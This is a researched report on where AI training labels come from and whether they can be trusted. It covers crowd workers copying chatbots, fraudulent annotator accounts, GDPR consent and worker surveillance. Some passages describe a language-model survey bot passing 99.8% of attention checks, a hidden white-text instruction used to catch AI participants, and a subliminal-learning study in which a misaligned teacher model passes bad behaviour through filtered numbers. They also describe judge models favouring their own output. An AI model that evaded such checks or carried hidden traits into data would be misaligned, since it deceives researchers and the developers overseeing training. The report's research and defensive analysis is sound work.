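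*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a larger follow-up on Prolific, put the share of workers using a language model at about a third. The researchers then tried to reduce it by randomly assigning 720 workers to different instructions and obstacles. Asking workers directly not to use a language model, and showing the abstract as an image they couldn't copy, lowered estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. Only 11 of the 31 workers identified by the most reliable signs of use, such as an impossibly fast finish, admitted it afterwards.

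The machine-written summaries were more similar to one another than the human ones were, but they kept more of the essential keywords (40% versus 31%). A project that rewards annotators only for quality could therefore favour those who submit machine-written text.

These figures are from 2023, and the researchers picked a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot. A more recent survey of 155 researchers, *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), confirms that the practice continues but doesn't give a rate. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed machine-written ones. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had, perhaps because they had run more studies or knew what to look for. People worried about the problem were probably more likely to respond. Nine of the 155 admitted using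 generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. Two said colleagues had lost their jobs for using AI, which one of them called "pretty much the one thing" that gets someone removed quickly. Mercor, which employed two of the three, says its contracts forbid using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it catches doing so.

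### Survey respondents that don't exist

In all these cases, a person was at the keyboard. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested whether a program could answer surveys without one. The program gave a language model an invented age, education, income and home state, and reminded it of its earlier answers. Westwood ran the program 300 times on each of 20 attention checks, the questions researchers use to catch bots and careless people. It failed 10 times in 6,000, a pass rate of 99.8%.

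The program's abilities were also hidden because it declined 97.7% of requests that few people could meet, such as writing code in Fortran, an old programming language. Using the program to complete a typical survey cost about five cents, while the usual payment for completing one was $1.50.

Westwood had also built software to imitate typing and mouse movements, but generated most of the answers without it to save time. The 99.8% therefore measures whether the answers were convincing, not whether a platform would have noticed the program. ResearchDMR replied that passing one survey's checks is much easier than going undetected on a managed panel, where the company can compare devices and behaviour across many surveys.

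A Prolific-funded study found few such programs in practice, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). The study's detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, but about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Most of the flagged answers were poor, which suggests they came from old-fashioned scripts more than from chatbots. In a test, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. But the 125 came from only five AI tools, so the result is weak evidence about other tools. Westwood objects that outsiders can't test the detector. The study also used participants with high approval ratings.

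The 1% is consistent with the earlier estimates of about a third, because pasting in a chatbot's paragraph is much easier than automating a whole survey. In a 2024 Prolific sample that Westwood cites, 34% of respondents said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions.

None of this research measures how often annotators copy preference comparisons on commercial projects. Specialists paid well for interesting work may copy less than crowd workers do, but a comparison takes one click, so copying leaves less evidence. A correct answer on a gold item no longer shows that a person was paying attention, because a chatbot can easily pick the obvious winner.

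### Finding copied choices

Software that detects machine-written text can't tell whether a person or a model produced a label that is just "A". In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose examining agreement between annotators instead. The buyer has a language model label the same items, then checks whether each annotator agrees with the others in ways that the model's labels can't explain.

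Suppose the model picks A in 100 comparisons, and two annotators each pick B in 30 of them. If their disagreements with the model were unrelated, they would both pick B in about 9. If they both pick B in 20, they have probably noticed something the model missed. Someone who copies the model will rarely pick B, and those few choices won't match anyone else's more often than chance.

The researchers tested this on 10,461 preference comparisons by replacing some annotators with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or usually gave the most common label. A real annotator scored higher than a simulated cheat 85% of the time on average. The figure was only 65% for ordinary agreement and 68% for the Dawid-Skene method, because copied labels agree with one another and so look reliable.

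An 85% success rate is useful for deciding whose work to inspect but too low to justify dismissing people. The simulation also treated all the original annotators as honest, which they may not have been. The method works best when the buyer guesses correctly which model the cheats are using. An annotator who sincerely agrees with that model will also score badly. As models get better at predicting people's choices, honest work will differ less from their predictions, and the method will have less to detect.

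*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) sets out a statistical test of whether a model can join a group of annotators without noticeably changing their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement. If a model passes the test on a task, readers can't tell from the usual agreement figures that it has replaced a person on that task.

### Sold, rented and shared accounts

A label can also come from a person other than the one in the record. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade accounts for data-work platforms, most often Outlier, which belongs to Scale AI. Outlier pays according to the account holder's country, so an American or European account is worth more to someone in Kenya or India than their own.

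The investigators posed as a Spanish resident and let a man with a Kenyan phone number start opening an Outlier account in that person's name. He connected through a residential proxy, a service that makes internet traffic appear to come from an ordinary home, in this case in Spain. The confirmation code reached the Spanish phone, and Outlier then asked for a photo of an identity document. The investigators stopped there, so they didn't find out whether the account would have passed the identity check.

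The investigators also posed as an account owner who wanted someone to do the work for 40% of the earnings. Six people from Kenya discussed the offer. One said a Canadian owner already gave him half, and another said Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. When the investigators tried to buy an account, the seller took $100 and delivered nothing, which is a reason to be careful with the sellers' other claims, including one man's boast of ten new accounts a day. The investigation shows that a market exists, but not what share of labels comes from it.

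Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it monitors behaviour for signs of fraud. It didn't directly answer whether it could be certain that the people who sign up are the ones who do the work.

Not knowing who produced a label can cause problems even if the annotator is excellent at the job. If five people share an account, the account's estimated accuracy doesn't describe any of them. One person running five accounts can make a single opinion look like a unanimous vote. A developer that pays for Canadians' judgments of what sounds polite may be training its model on judgments from Kenyans.

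### Checking identity and watching people work

An identity check shows that someone had a valid document when the account was opened or last checked. It makes inventing hundreds of annotators harder, but does little to stop an owner from passing the check and handing over the password. Repeating a face check at unpredictable moments would make renting out an account more awkward, because the owner would have to be available, but the owner could still be copying from a chatbot. Such checks are also contentious. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints about Outlier's identity checks and tracking in October 2026, and that Scale AI rejects them.

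Keystroke records are good evidence when the task involves writing. In the Prolific experiment, the classifier labeled 55% of summaries as machine-written when the worker had copied text, and 9% when they hadn't. Veselovsky and colleagues point out that a project that blocks copying to discourage cheating also loses this evidence. For a preference comparison, the software can record little except timing and mouse movements. These can expose someone who chooses between two long answers in four seconds, but not someone who reads a chatbot's verdict on their phone and waits a minute before clicking.

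Different checks also catch different people. In a study reported in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) hid an instruction in white text that normally only software would read. Sixteen participants followed it, but Google's bot detector gave only two of them a suspicious score. Some participants who passed every check still gave identical nonsensical answers.

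AI-text detectors are the weakest of the common measures. In the 2023 Mechanical Turk study, the detector GPTZero recognised only six of ten ChatGPT summaries, although the researchers' own classifier, trained for that task, did far better. Detectors have improved since, but so has AI writing. Cox obtained guidance for people who review contractors' work on OpenAI projects, which forbids all such tools as unreliable. Reviewers look instead for repetitive wording, typical AI punctuation and very fast work. They mustn't tell annotators what raised their suspicion, because that would help people hide their use of AI, but this leaves someone who has been wrongly accused with nothing specific to answer.

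Supervised sessions, in person or over video, give the strongest evidence that a particular person made a particular judgment. They are expensive and intrusive, so few projects could label everything this way. A developer could instead supervise a small random sample and use it to estimate how much copying happens elsewhere. Suppose supervised annotators match a popular chatbot's choices 65% of the time, and unsupervised ones match them 72% of the time on similar items. If people who copy match it every time, then

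share copied = (72 − 65) / (100 − 65) = 20%

With 2,000 labels from each group, this estimate could easily be off by eight percentage points. It would be too low if annotators used a different chatbot, and could be too high or too low if people judge differently when watched. It would still be better than the vendor's assurances, which are mostly what buyers have now.

### When the label openly comes from a model

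AI feedback avoids the problem of false origins if the developer records the model, its version and its instructions, but these records don't establish whether the labels are any good. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) cites two early comparisons. GPT-3.5 did better than crowd workers but not trained annotators in one, and GPT-4 did better than both groups in the other. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) cites work in which small changes to the instructions altered the labels and models did worse on subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech and sarcasm.

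On preference comparisons, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 matched people's choices 85% of the time, leaving out ties, while people matched each other 81% of the time. A model can get the higher agreement rate without judging better than people if it always picks the most popular answer. In the earlier example of a three-to-one split in tastes, two people agree 62.5% of the time, but such a model would agree with a person 75% of the time.

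Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern. GPT-4's labels were more closely related to a human annotator's choices than two experts' labels were to each other. But after the researchers accounted for GPT-4's labels, people still agreed with one another in ways that none of the five models tested could reproduce. Newer models may be able to reproduce some of that agreement.

When a person approves a label suggested by a model, the label comes partly from each. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators on subjective tasks. Suggestions from a model didn't make the annotators faster, but did make them more confident and moved their labels strongly towards the model's. When the researchers tested the model against those labels, it appeared to perform much better than it did against labels from people working alone. A record of such a label should therefore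 include the model's suggestion as well as the name of the person who approved it.

### Models that prefer their own work

Models used as judges also tend to favour their own answers. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models could often recognise their own writing, and that those trained to recognise it better also favoured it more. A model may favour its own answer because that answer is better, so a fair test needs an independent measure of quality. The research group Epoch AI graded recent models' work by hand against the standard it expects of its employees, and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that models favoured their own output over better human work.

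The preference can extend to related models. In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li, Sun and colleagues found that judge models favoured models trained on data the judges had generated. A developer that uses the same model to write demonstrations and to choose between answers from the model trained on them may therefore see progress that wouldn't appear with a different judge.

Using a judge from an unrelated model family should reduce this bias, but the developer can only do this if it knows where the answers and labels came from. For example, an annotator who secretly consults a chatbot may be asking it to judge an answer it wrote.

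### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pass on a trait through data that has no visible connection with it. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before this training. In other experiments, a teacher trained to behave badly passed on some of its bad behaviour through filtered numbers.

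The effect appeared when the teacher and student had started as the same model, or nearly the same, and mostly disappeared otherwise. This is probably because two copies of a model store information in the same way, so training the student to imitate the teacher on any subject moves its parameters towards the teacher's in general. Another model given the same numbers detects nothing about owls in them.

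Reading the data or filtering it by subject therefore can't rule out such a transfer, but a record of which model wrote it would at least identify the risk. Undisclosed copying makes the risk harder to identify. If an annotator on an OpenAI project submits ChatGPT's writing as a demonstration, the teacher and student models could be closely related without anyone at the company knowing.

In these experiments, the student model learned to imitate text. A choice between two existing answers contains much less information, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about preference labels. Thousands of choices by one model could still form a pattern, and they certainly transmit the model's visible preferences, such as a preference for long answers.

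### Tasks written with a competitor's model

Published accounts describe individual workers using AI against their vendor's rules. The retail specialist who switched off the time-tracking software used chatbots to help write tasks, and Cox's contractors describe others losing their jobs for using AI. These accounts don't show that any vendor organised the practice or knowingly sold the results, so they don't establish the more specific claim that vendors write tasks and rubrics with one developer's model and sell them to its competitor as human work.

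Some use of competitors' models is also legitimate, or at least has an innocent purpose. Buyers want tasks that are difficult for current models, so a vendor has good reason to test each draft task on several models and discard the easy tasks. The competitors' models then influence which tasks the vendor keeps, although they haven't written any of them.

Proving the stronger claim would require something like matching the text of delivered tasks against the model developer's usage logs, and both are private. It seems very likely that some tasks sold as human work contain text from a competitor's model, given how many people do this work under time pressure, but there's no good public evidence of a company policy behind it.

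### Datasheets, CrowdWorkSheets and OASIS

Several standard formats exist for documenting where data came from. They differ mainly in how much they cover about the people who made it.

| Format | Unit described | Information about annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheets for Datasets (Gebru and colleagues, 2018) | A whole dataset | Who collected the data and how they were paid |
| CrowdWorkSheets (Díaz and colleagues, 2022) | The annotation of a dataset | How the project chose, instructed and paid annotators, and which of their backgrounds and perspectives mattered |
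| OASIS data provenance metadata (draft, 2026) | A database, table or column | The origin of the data in general, not of each label |

A datasheet is a list of questions that a dataset's creators answer in prose, covering its purpose, contents, collection and intended uses. CrowdWorkSheets asks more about disagreement, including whether the creators kept individual labels or only a combined one. It is the best of the three for human feedback data, because a proper answer has to describe the guidelines and the choice of platform. But prose answers about a whole dataset can't help an engineer find the 40 annotators who used a faulty translation.

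OASIS, which publishes technical standards, is working on metadata that software can read. Its *Call for Participation* lists Cisco, IBM, Intel and Microsoft among the companies proposing the work, which is meant to provide consistent tags down to individual columns. In May 2026 the responsible committee approved version 1.0 for public review with six votes, one more than it needed, according to OASIS's *Data Provenance (DPS) TC* (2026).

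*How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*, by the committee's co-chair, Bobbit, refers to eight essential categories of metadata identified by an industry group, the Data & Trust Alliance. According to the group's *Data Provenance Standards* (2023), only the date on which data was generated appeared consistently in existing metadata when the categories were published. A tag on a column could mark its labels as human-made, but it couldn't show that one annotator had copied 200 of them from a chatbot.

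None of these formats by itself requires anyone to check the answers. The dataset's creator fills in the form, often relying on what a vendor reported. The summaries of training data that some laws now require are usually less detailed than these forms. A digital signature can show that nobody has altered a record since a certain account signed it, but not that the record is true.

Under the contract, a buyer could choose 100 delivered labels at random and ask the vendor for the identity check, session log and payment record behind each one. If every label has all three records in order, the buyer can be fairly confident that the same is true of at least 97% of the delivery. This check would expose invented annotators and careless record-keeping, but it would not catch a chemist who copied a chatbot's verdict.

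## Permission to use the data, and the privacy of the people behind it

An audit of session logs and payment records can show that a real person made a label, but not that the developer has permission to use it. That permission can depend on people who never dealt with the vendor.

Suppose a woman in Lyon pastes her brother's message about his debts into a chatbot and asks for help replying. She gives the answer a thumbs down. The developer later sends the conversation, with two new answers, to a paid annotator in Rome, who picks the better one while software records the screen. This process has produced personal data about the woman, the annotator and the brother, who does not know about it.

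### Consent, contract and legitimate interest

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about identifiable living people. A company needs a legal ground for each purpose for which it uses this information. The law lists six grounds, and three matter most here.

Consent must be free, specific and informed, and the person can withdraw it later. Contract covers only the uses of data needed to deliver what the person signed up for. Legitimate interest doesn't require the person's agreement, but the company has to justify its use of the data. Guidance from the European Data Protection Board, EDPB (2026), lists three conditions, all of which must hold: the company or someone else has a legitimate interest, using the data is necessary for it, and the person's own interests and rights don't outweigh it. The person can also object. The guidance is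 about scraping websites for AI training, but the conditions come from the GDPR and apply equally to chats.

| Person | Consent | Contract | Legitimate interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user in Lyon | Valid if she has a real choice and clear information | Covers answering her question, but probably not training a later model | Possible, if she can object |
| The annotator in Rome | Doubtful if refusing costs them work | Covers assigning tasks and paying for them | Possible for fraud checks, if they are proportionate |
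| The brother | Nobody asked him, and his sister can't agree for him | He has none with the developer | The only realistic ground of the three |

The brother is in the weakest position, because he can't object to something he doesn't know about, and the developer doesn't know whom to tell. Removing names before an annotator sees the conversation would help, though the family details might still identify him.

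Some of the information that users often type into chatbots, such as details of their health, religion or sexuality, has extra protection. So does biometric data that a company uses to identify someone. To use any of this data, the company needs a further justification, such as explicit consent, and a legitimate interest isn't enough.

The GDPR mainly protects people in the EU and customers of companies based there. The English learners in Malaysia and Vietnam whose chats Katya graded for Mercor would probably have to rely on their own countries' laws.

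Annotators also often lack the information that valid consent requires. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* notes that workers often don't know who they are labelling data for or what the data will be used for. A worker who knows the buyer only as "the client" can't make an informed decision about sharing a CV with it.

### A change to the GDPR under negotiation

The European Commission has proposed a new Article 88c as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The article would make clear that companies may rely on legitimate interest to train and test AI systems with personal data, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reports that member states opposed the article in a draft compromise in April 2026. But on 21 October they agreed on a position that would open personal data to AI training,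 according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"). noyb called this "digital expropriation". The European Parliament also has to agree before the law can change.

Another part of the Commission's proposal could affect annotators more. Information would stop counting as personal data for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the person. If a vendor keeps an annotator's name and gives the developer only an ID such as "a-20417", the developer might then have no GDPR duties towards that annotator. *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* ("Planned changes to the GDPR"; Turki, 2026) reports that a European Trade Union Institute study concluded the package would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers have requested their own data to defend their rights at work, and an annotator could use the same right to find out why a vendor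 blocked their account.

### What four companies do with consumer chats

The table sets out the terms for personal accounts that the four companies had published by the end of 2025. The companies revise these terms often, so anyone relying on one should check the current version.

| Company | Default and opt-out | Retention | Human review | Effect of a thumbs up or down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Training is on; users can switch it off | Until the user deletes the chat, then usually up to 30 days | Staff and contractors may read chats to improve models, investigate abuse or give support | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out |
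| Anthropic (Claude) | Users choose, with the switch preset to on | Up to five years with training on; otherwise 30 days after deletion | Limited mainly to safety cases and chats sent as feedback | Anthropic keeps the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it |
| Google (Gemini) | Training is on for adults; users can turn off "Keep Activity" | 18 months by default; up to three years for chats that people have reviewed | Reviewers, including contractors, read a sample that Google has separated from accounts | Google may use the feedback and related chat even with the setting off |
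| Meta (Meta AI) | Training is on, with no general off switch; people in the EU can file an objection | No fixed period | Automated or human | Little, because the chats are already available for training |

Three of the companies also treat business customers differently. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't train on business customers' chats by default.

Anthropic's terms changed the most in 2025. The company had not previously trained on consumer chats, but in August it announced that users could choose whether to allow it, and gave existing users until 8 October to decide. Agreeing lengthened the retention period from 30 days to five years. The switch was already on, so leaving it on is weak evidence that someone wanted to take part. Under the GDPR, silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count as consent, so a company that uses such a switch needs another legal basis for training in the EU.

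Under Google's three-year retention period, deleting a chat from an account doesn't delete the reviewer's copy if a reviewer has already seen it. Courts can also require a company to keep data it has promised to delete. For several months in 2025, a US court order in *The New York Times*'s copyright case required OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted.

The thumbs buttons are the easiest part of these terms to misunderstand. The woman in Lyon may have turned training off because she discusses family matters, but her thumbs down could still make the whole conversation available for training, including her brother's message. These votes can affect a product, as in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. A reward model can't learn from a rating without the prompt and the answer, so the developer does need some of the conversation. But the developer could collect only the last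 exchange, or show the user what it is about to collect and ask again.

### Why deletion is hard after training

A developer who has kept good records can easily delete a comparison from a file, but removing its effect from a reward model is much harder because each comparison changes how the model learns from later ones.

Suppose, for example, that a reward model has one adjustable number, w, which starts at 0 and represents how strongly the model favours plain language. In each of two records, the annotator chose the plainer answer. The model gives that choice a probability of 1/(1+exp(−w)), and training then raises w by 1 minus that probability.

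- The first record has a probability of 0.50, so w rises to 0.50.
- The second has a probability of 0.62, so w rises by another 0.38, to 0.88.

The first annotator now asks for their record to be deleted. Subtracting that record's 0.50 leaves w at 0.38. But a model trained only on the second record would have ended at 0.50, because it would have predicted that record less accurately and so made a larger update. A real reward model has billions of such numbers and many thousands of records, and developers don't normally store each record's contribution.

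The reliable way to remove a record's influence is to retrain the model without it. Developers can reduce the retraining needed by dividing the data into, say, ten parts, training a separate reward model on each and averaging their scores. Deleting a record then requires retraining only one of the ten models, although each learns from less data. Developers can also try to adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the record, but they can't easily prove that this has worked.

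Neither approach changes the chatbots that the old reward model has already helped to train, or the labels those chatbots have since produced. The same chain of training and labelling made the faulty Spanish batch so expensive to correct. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* argues that the right to object becomes "largely theoretical" once a model has learned from the data.

How much this matters depends on what remains. One vote between two explanations of why the sea is salty leaves a tiny trace that probably reveals nothing about the annotator. The brother's message is a greater risk if a developer trains a chatbot to imitate text that includes it, because language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. A reward model that outputs only a number can't reproduce the message, although someone with access to the model might still be able to test whether the message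 was in the training data. Developers should therefore prioritise removing private text before training and honouring objections quickly. A short waiting period between collection and training would give users time to change their minds.

### The complaints against Outlier

On 27 October 2026 noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI over its Outlier platform, two with the Austrian regulator and one each with the regulators in France, Italy and the Netherlands. According to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), the platform has more than 900,000 workers, but each complaint concerns one person. Rijo (2026) explains in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* that Scale AI has no main office in the EU, so no single national regulator takes the lead. The four regulators could therefore reach different conclusions.

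The complaints make three allegations.

The first is that Outlier's pages contain trackers, small pieces of code that send data about a visit to other companies. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) describes a recording of one Dutch worker's network traffic on 22 May 2026 that showed connections to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google and five other services. According to the French complaint, a tracker called Fullstory logged cursor movements and typing, and contacted outside servers every few seconds. The complaints also list trackers belonging to TikTok and Facebook. Meta, which owns Facebook, bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025 and is also one of its customers.

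noyb also objects to repeated identity checks by a company called Persona, which involve official documents and video of the worker's face. The remaining allegation is that Scale AI never answered requests from four workers for copies of their data.

Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" on 28 October. It told Reuters that it discloses its practices and requires contributors' consent. It said it uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and pay people correctly. Popular AI reported that the company also said it doesn't sell contributors' personal data or use it to train customers' models. noyb has asked for investigations and possible fines. No regulator had announced a ruling by early November.

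Scale AI's own documents complicate its argument about consent. Its *Privacy Policy* (2025) justifies identity checks by a legitimate interest in reducing fraud, and acknowledges that some countries' laws may treat the resulting face measurements as biometric data. If EU regulators agree that they are biometric data used to identify people, Scale AI will need a further justification. This version of the policy dates from September 2025, and a newer one appeared in March 2026. A separate notice about screen monitoring, dated 19 August 2026, explicitly relies on legitimate interest instead of consent. Popular AI explains that accepting the browser's request to share a screen gives only technical permission.

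The allegation about unanswered requests should be the easiest to settle, since the GDPR normally gives a company one month to respond and both sides should have the emails. EU rules require consent for any tracker a site doesn't strictly need, so regulators will have to examine what each tracker did and what the workers had agreed to. The identity checks are the hardest to judge, because Outlier has good reason to make some.

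### Checking annotators without watching everything

The trade in Outlier accounts is a fraud problem for Scale AI, and identity checks protect users as well as the company. If the annotator in Rome has rented out their account, a stranger may be reading the brother's message. When AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether account trading could expose sensitive material to malicious people, Outlier gave only a general statement about its safeguards.

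The trade also puts the account owners' privacy at risk. A man approached AlgorithmWatch's investigators through a WhatsApp group, asked for the address and phone number of their supposed Spanish resident, and began opening an account in that person's name. Another member of the group later invited the supposed Spaniard to join a credit card fraud.

Under the GDPR, usefulness isn't enough to justify a check. The company also has to ask whether something less intrusive would work as well.

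| Practice | What it could catch | Less intrusive alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document and face check when an account opens | Invented people and stolen identities | Keep the result and date, and delete the images soon afterwards |
| Repeated face checks | Accounts that owners have sold or rented out | Check at random, or when a login looks unusual |
| Screenshots about once a minute | A chatbot open in another tab | Record a small, announced sample of sessions |
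| Advertising trackers | Probably no cheating | Remove them from the pages where people work |

Scale AI's 2025 policy allowed it to keep verification data for up to two years after a contributor last used the service. Keeping data for a long time helps a company investigate fraud it discovers late, but it also leaves more images for an intruder to steal, and Mercor has already had a breach.

At one image a minute, screen monitoring produces 480 screenshots in an eight-hour day, which may include private messages, other tabs and information about people unconnected with the work. According to its screen-monitoring notice, Scale AI deletes ordinary screenshots after seven days unless an investigation needs them, and may keep screen video for 90 days. The tool doesn't record the webcam or microphone. Automated detection can lead to a suspended account or withheld pay, in severe cases after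 a single image. An annotator should at least be able to see that image and ask a person to review the decision.

Contributors may refuse the monitoring and stay on Outlier, but they can't do paid work on projects that require it. Someone whose only available project requires monitoring hardly has a free choice. The monitoring also can't catch the annotator described earlier who reads a chatbot's verdict on a phone. Comparing annotators' choices with a chatbot's could reveal some copying without collecting anything about the annotators' homes or faces.

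Thomas Le Bonniec, a sociology researcher at the research group DiPLab, which worked with noyb, said in the announcement that people would find such surveillance unacceptable in any other form of employment in the EU. Elsewhere, such monitoring has already spread to ordinary employees, whose recorded work is now used as training data.

### Recordings of people at work

In April 2026 Meta began collecting keystrokes, mouse movements and other activity from its employees under its Model Capability Initiative. These records are closer to demonstrations than judgments, because they show a model how people use computers. A Meta spokesperson, quoted by RTÉ, said that models learning to complete everyday tasks need real examples. Participation was compulsory for most employees, so the programme can't have depended on their consent.

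In June, data from the programme became accessible across Meta. According to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* (2026), screenshots seen by Business Insider showed that the exposed material included private conversations, transcriptions and information about people's performance. Meta rated the incident SEV 2, on a scale where SEV 0 is the most serious. Washenko's *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (2026) reported on 22 June that Meta had paused the programme. Meta said it was investigating and had no indication that employees had improperly accessed the data.

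One employee complained that Meta hadn't locked down the data "as originally promised". Even perfect access controls wouldn't prevent a recording of one employee's screen from also capturing messages from colleagues and people outside the company.

Developers also want files that workers made for someone else. According to RTÉ, OpenAI has reportedly asked contractors, through the vendor Handshake AI, to upload documents, spreadsheets and code from past and current jobs. A contractor who wrote a sales plan for a former employer usually doesn't own it, and can't give permission on behalf of the customers named in it. The contractor may also take on legal risk. For example, DeleteMe, a company that sells privacy services, says in *Is Outlier AI a Scam?* that Outlier's terms make annotators cover Outlier's legal costs if their work leads to a claim.

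### Buying a company's messages

A start-up that closes or changes owners can offer all its records at once. The Chinese news service 财闻 reported in August 2026, in *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据* ("AI training turns to chat logs, email and other real work data"), that Mercor was looking for such companies. It wanted their code, emails, shared files, recordings of online meetings and messages from Slack, a workplace chat service.

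One of the companies was Warmly, a start-up that had announced in late June that HubSpot would acquire it. Eight days later its founder, Max Greenwald, received an email from Mercor offering up to $300,000 to buy or license its internal records, including transcripts of staff meetings. The offer is evidence of demand and a price, but the report doesn't establish that Warmly accepted it. Bobby Samuels, who runs the data company Protege, said the demand arose because AI labs had largely finished scraping the web and now needed real interactions between people.

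A company that owns its Slack archive may still lack the right to sell everything in it for training. Its employees wrote the messages to do their jobs, and some will have mentioned an illness, a pay dispute or a colleague's divorce. Under the GDPR, a new use generally has to be compatible with the purpose for which the company collected the data. The seller would also have to tell former employees about the new use and handle their objections, which is unlikely if the company has closed. A buyer could reduce the harm by accepting only selected projects, removing personal conversations and asking the people involved for permission. These steps cost money, and heavy editing would remove some of the natural interaction the buyer is paying for.

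Consumer chats can be transferred to a new owner in the same way. A proposed sale of users' chats by Character.AI, an AI companion service, has led to a dispute.

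## Who can read, change or buy the data

A user who lets a developer train on a chat may not realise how many strangers can read it. 凤凰网 reports that Katya had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software before she could start work at Mercor. For her second project, grading users' conversations, Mercor scheduled an induction call for 45 minutes after she signed, on a Sunday evening.

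Katya had to read and grade those conversations, but she did not need to change anyone else's grades. Someone who can read a record can copy or sell it, and someone who can also edit it can change what the model learns without taking any data.

Giving annotators too much read access can also make the labels less reliable. An annotator who sees colleagues' choices before voting no longer gives an independent opinion, and gold items no longer test accuracy once annotators can look up the answers.

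### What each job requires

| Role | Needs to read | Needs to add or change |
|---|---|---|
| Public user | Their own chats | Votes on the answers they receive |
| Annotator | The guidelines and the items assigned to them | Their own labels, until they submit them |
| Reviewer | Submitted labels on one project | Corrections, stored beside the original label |
| Vendor staff | The projects they manage; for a few, names and payment details | Guidelines, assignments and the status of accounts |
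| Subcontractor | The part of the data it handles | Its own deliveries |
| Developer | Delivered records, normally without annotators' names | The choice of which records enter training |

People often have access to more data than they need, because giving a whole team one shared folder is quicker than working out what each person needs. According to The Information, a central data team manages the vendors at OpenAI, while at some other developers individual teams or researchers often make their own contracts. A central team can keep one list of everyone outside the company who holds its data. If a dozen researchers each hire a vendor, the company may have trouble compiling that list after a breach.

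### Five controls and their limits

Role-based access attaches permissions to a job instead of a person. When an annotator moves from a medical project to a legal one, they lose access to the medical files and gain access to the legal ones. This stops people from browsing files outside their project and limits what a thief can do with a stolen password. It can't stop an annotator from photographing the items they have to read.

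A vendor can also give each client separate storage, passwords and chat channels, so that an intruder who gets into one client's project can't move straight into another's. This costs more, and the vendor's managers still carry what they learned on one client's project to the next.

Redaction removes names and similar details from a conversation before an annotator sees it. This reduces the harm from a leak, though what remains may still identify someone. Redaction can also change the annotator's judgment. For example, if the software deletes the user's age, the annotator can't tell whether an answer about alcohol suits the person who asked.

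Logs record who opened or changed each file. A company can use them to establish which files an intruder reached, but they don't prevent unauthorized access or changes by themselves. The people whose actions appear in a log shouldn't be able to edit it.

Signing each version of a dataset lets a developer detect later changes. Suppose a vendor delivers a file of 40,000 comparisons. A program calculates a hash, a short string that depends on every character in the file, and the vendor signs the hash with a secret key. Before training, the developer calculates the hash again and checks it against the signed one. If anyone has changed even a single A to a B, the two hashes won't match, and the developer can go back to the signed copy. An intruder who can use the vendor's key can get past this check by signing the hash of the altered file.

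The guidelines need the same protection, because labels made under altered instructions, like those from the faulty Spanish translation, would still carry valid signatures.

### Scale AI's open documents

Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Scale AI had run work for Google, Meta and xAI through Google Docs that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. The reporters viewed thousands of pages in 85 documents. Some were marked "confidential". Others listed annotators' names, private email addresses and suspected cheating.

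Scale AI said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing from its systems. Business Insider found no sign that hackers had used the documents, but this isn't very reassuring, because a company may have no useful record of who read documents shared through open links.

That same month, Meta paid $14.3 billion for its stake in Scale AI, which gave Scale's clients a different reason to worry. Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* cites a Reuters report that Google planned to leave because rival developers feared that their plans and technical methods would leak. TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI with $1B+ revenue* (2025) reports that OpenAI also stopped using Scale AI because of the conflict of interest. The investment may not have been the only reason, since Bloomberg reported at the time that OpenAI had already been winding down the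 work.

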